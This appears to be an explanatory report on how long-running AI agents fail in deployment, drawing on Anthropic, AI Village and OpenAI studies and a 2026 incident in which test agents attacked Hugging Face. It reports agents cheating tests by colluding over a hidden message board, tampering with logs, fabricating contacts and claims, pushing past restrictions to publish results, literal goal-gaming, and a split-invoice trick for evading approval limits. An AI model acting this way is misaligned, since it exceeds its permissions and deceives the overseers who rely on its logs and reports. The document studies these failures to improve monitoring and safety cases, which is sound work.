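In an experiment, the tester chooses the tasks, the environment and the stopping point, whereas deployed agents deal with customers, colleagues and events that nobody scripted. Companies that provide agents can measure how people use them, and a few organisations have run agents for months in an office or online. In 2026, detailed reports also appeared on agents that had misbehaved at the companies developing them.

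### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data it can examine only individual tool calls, which it can't reliably link into sessions.

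A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. The data can't separate these causes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and a faster model shortens turns even if people trust it more.

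Claude Code users have to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, instead of approving every step. They may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

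The invoice agent may start running at three in the morning, when nobody is watching, so the firm relies more on the agent to stop and ask. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The data don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API. By this estimate, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% involved a person in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the averages are a poor guide to an agent with a different job. For example, if the invoice agent makes ten tool calls in a run and one is a payment, 10% of its calls are irreversible.

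A sample of separate calls also can't show whether an agent followed a rule about order. An agent that asks for approval and then pays makes the same two calls as one that pays first. The sample also can't include calls that an agent should have made but didn't. Some of the most autonomous uses resembled always-on agents. One of these, monitoring email for urgent business messages, had an average risk score of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. If such an agent misses an urgent message, there is no alert to score.

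Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When the user was a novice in the subject, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% when the user was at an intermediate level or above. This suggests the invoice agent should send its questions to someone who understands purchasing.

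That study covers only interactive sessions and leaves out the rest, which Anthropic describes as "a substantial share of activity". Agents that start work without a prompt from a person are among those left out, so these studies don't show how long always-on agents run or how often they fail.

### A shop run by agents

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people stocked the shelves. Its history was too long to fit in a prompt, so it kept notes.

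The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lost money. Claudius, the agent running it, made some mistakes that could have appeared in a test of a single task, such as selling metal cubes for less than they cost and, for a time, telling customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Other failures took days to appear. An employee questioned Claudius's 25% staff discount, since nearly all the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so a test that ended with the announcement would have recorded a success.

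On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning it was claiming to be a person who would deliver products wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't fully understand what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. A tester who examined only the agent's behaviour would have found it working properly again and missed the false record in its notes.

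In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the agent, Claudius, got newer models, better tools and revised instructions. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a product request.

Adding a second agent as Claudius's manager worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to their use of the same underlying model.

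The two agents sometimes sent each other messages all night about "eternal transcendence", and one message gave the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes. An agent could finish each reply properly and the exchange would still continue. Better prompts eventually stopped these exchanges. A counter on follow-up events, like the one suggested for the invoice agent, would have stopped them whatever the agents wrote.

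We can't tell from the trial which change improved the profits, because Anthropic kept altering the system without clearly separating the two phases, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. After one of them claimed, without evidence, that many colleagues had voted for a certain name for the manager, Claudius announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The invoice agent's mistakes would be more expensive, because it sends the money itself.

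### Months in the AI Village

The AI Village is a longer trial with several agents. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports that from April to December of that year the organisers set 16 goals, including raising money for charity, for agents built on 19 models. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them shared a group chat. They worked two hours each weekday at first and about four by the end. Over nine months, that comes to roughly 400 to 800 hours of operation, or 16 to 33 days of running continuously.

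According to the AI Village project's FAQ, the software encourages an agent after every 40 actions to write down what to keep. The agent then starts a new session with its notes, which persist from one goal to the next. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them and sometimes loses important information. For example, an agent may stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

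Notes can also preserve a mistaken belief. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded the results as software errors, which led it to expect more of them. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same belief. The Village had only one copy of each model, so its results can't show this. A tester could find out by starting some copies with the old notes and others with none.

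False beliefs also spread between agents. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed the list existed and wasted more than eight hours. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this can get worse when other agents document a false claim and base decisions on it. Correcting the original note then isn't enough, because the claim remains in the other agents' records.

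Some agents followed the wording of a goal but not its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro was supposed to empty an inbox, and it archived every email at once. A test that checked for an empty inbox would have passed the agent, but an invoice agent that archived every invoice this way would leave every supplier unpaid.

Later models did better in several ways. GPT-5.2, for example, did not abandon its goals to work on spreadsheets, as o3 often had. Agents still needed oversight, however. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, of which only dozens reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. Agents now need the organisers' approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first.

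Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs. They show that an agent can behave in a certain way, but not how often it will.

### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model, but paused that access because its evaluations had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying.

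A rare failure can become likely when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a restriction, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A test that ends after a few attempts will miss most of this risk.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. After about an hour of trying, the model submitted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this couldn't undo the disclosure because other participants had already seen the model's idea and used it in their own entries. The case also shows the need to specify whose instructions take priority when two sources conflict.

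OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. For example, if payments above $10,000 need a second manager's approval, the invoice agent could ask a supplier to replace an $18,000 invoice with two for $9,000. Each payment would be within the limit, but the company would pay the full $18,000 without the second manager's approval.

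OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Agent-C and ContrAgent also take earlier actions into account, but they check them against rules written in advance. A rule on each supplier's monthly total would catch the split invoice, but only if the firm had thought to write one. A monitor that judges where a sequence of actions is heading might catch it without such a rule, but it can't prove compliance.

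The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long stretches of work, and it trained the new model to remember them better. The invoice firm could test for this weakness by giving its agent an instruction and checking thousands of steps later whether the agent still follows it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The results depend partly on chance, because the model doesn't always repeat the same action. The replays also cover only the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

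OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. If that period was four weeks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.75 incidents a week, or 39 a year. The report is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since OpenAI was also adjusting the safeguards to interrupt less often.

Monitoring a whole trajectory is harder for an always-on agent, whose trajectory may cover years. A monitor that reads only the current run would miss a plan that the agent left in its notes during an earlier run. The monitor could rely on summaries of earlier runs, but those can be incomplete or out of date, like the agent's own summaries.

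### Hundreds of agents in one incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack, which at first seemed to involve only one or two. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in the test, and that this led to the attack.

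These numbers show that assuming agents fail independently can lead to large errors. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack, about one would be expected to join. It is also unclear how to count the failures in this incident. Hugging Face suffered one coordinated attack, but 58% of the agents in contact with one another took part, so counting attackers instead of attacks makes the failure rate 700 times as high.

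Investigators have to examine the agents' trajectories together to understand such an incident, because a message that looks harmless in one trajectory may be part of a plan that other agents are carrying out. The message board also worked as a shared store, which the system's designers hadn't intended. The argument that correct runs make a correct system holds only if nothing outside a run changes its store, so a firm with several agents should look for every place where one agent can write and another can read.

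A monitor also needs an accurate record, but Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A firm should therefore keep logs where its agents can't change them, and compare them with outside records such as the bank's.

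It also matters which activities a company monitors. The attack came from an evaluation, but OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the highest risk.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and added a deadline. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false:

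```
G (alert → F≤30 minutes (cleared ∨ halted))
```

Ordinary code can enforce this rule, because halting the process doesn't require the agent to cooperate or a person to make a decision. But the rule lets the process continue for up to half an hour. For an agent that sends payments, pausing the process before investigating would be safer.

### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total operating time. Incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and the total operating time is usually unknown. Ten incidents would mean one per 100 agent-years if the agents had run for a combined 1,000 years, but one per 100,000 agent-years if they had run for a million. If people noticed only one failure in five, the true rate would be five times as high.

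The AI Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This count understates how often agents made false claims, because some did so without expressing any such intention.

Most of the published information comes from companies that sell the models, but the Hugging Face incident had some outside scrutiny. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports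 that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. An investigation limited to that week can't establish whether agents had done similar things before.

Selective reporting is a smaller problem for someone designing tests, because one well-documented case is enough to show what can go wrong. The invoice firm could check whether its agent resumes a practice it agreed to stop, or whether false notes spread between agents.

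### Safety cases and duties during operation

A developer has to decide whether to continue even when it can't estimate a failure rate precisely. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

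*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 support including development, since they happened during internal use and testing, and a safety case written only for public release would have come too late to address them.

After the attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This made the start of the run depend on evidence of safety, though the larger run may produce behaviour that smaller ones don't reveal.

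A safety case covers a particular context, and an always-on agent's context keeps changing as its notes accumulate. The invoice firm's case should therefore also list the events that would require it to reconsider each claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out without a recorded approval | A proof about the payment code, and a search for other ways to pay | The agent gets a new tool |
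| The notes contain no false permissions | Regular snapshots of the store | A permission that nobody can trace to a manager |
| The agent answers invoices within five days | Records of monitored use | A new model, or more late answers than the firm accepts |
| The owner can stop the agent | Stop orders during tests, including in the middle of a payment | A change to the surrounding software |

Some legal duties also apply after an assessment. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models the company has released, and in some cases models it uses internally, when the risk comes from their getting around oversight.

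The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will also require providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the firm would have to arrange this monitoring itself or require it in its contract with the provider.
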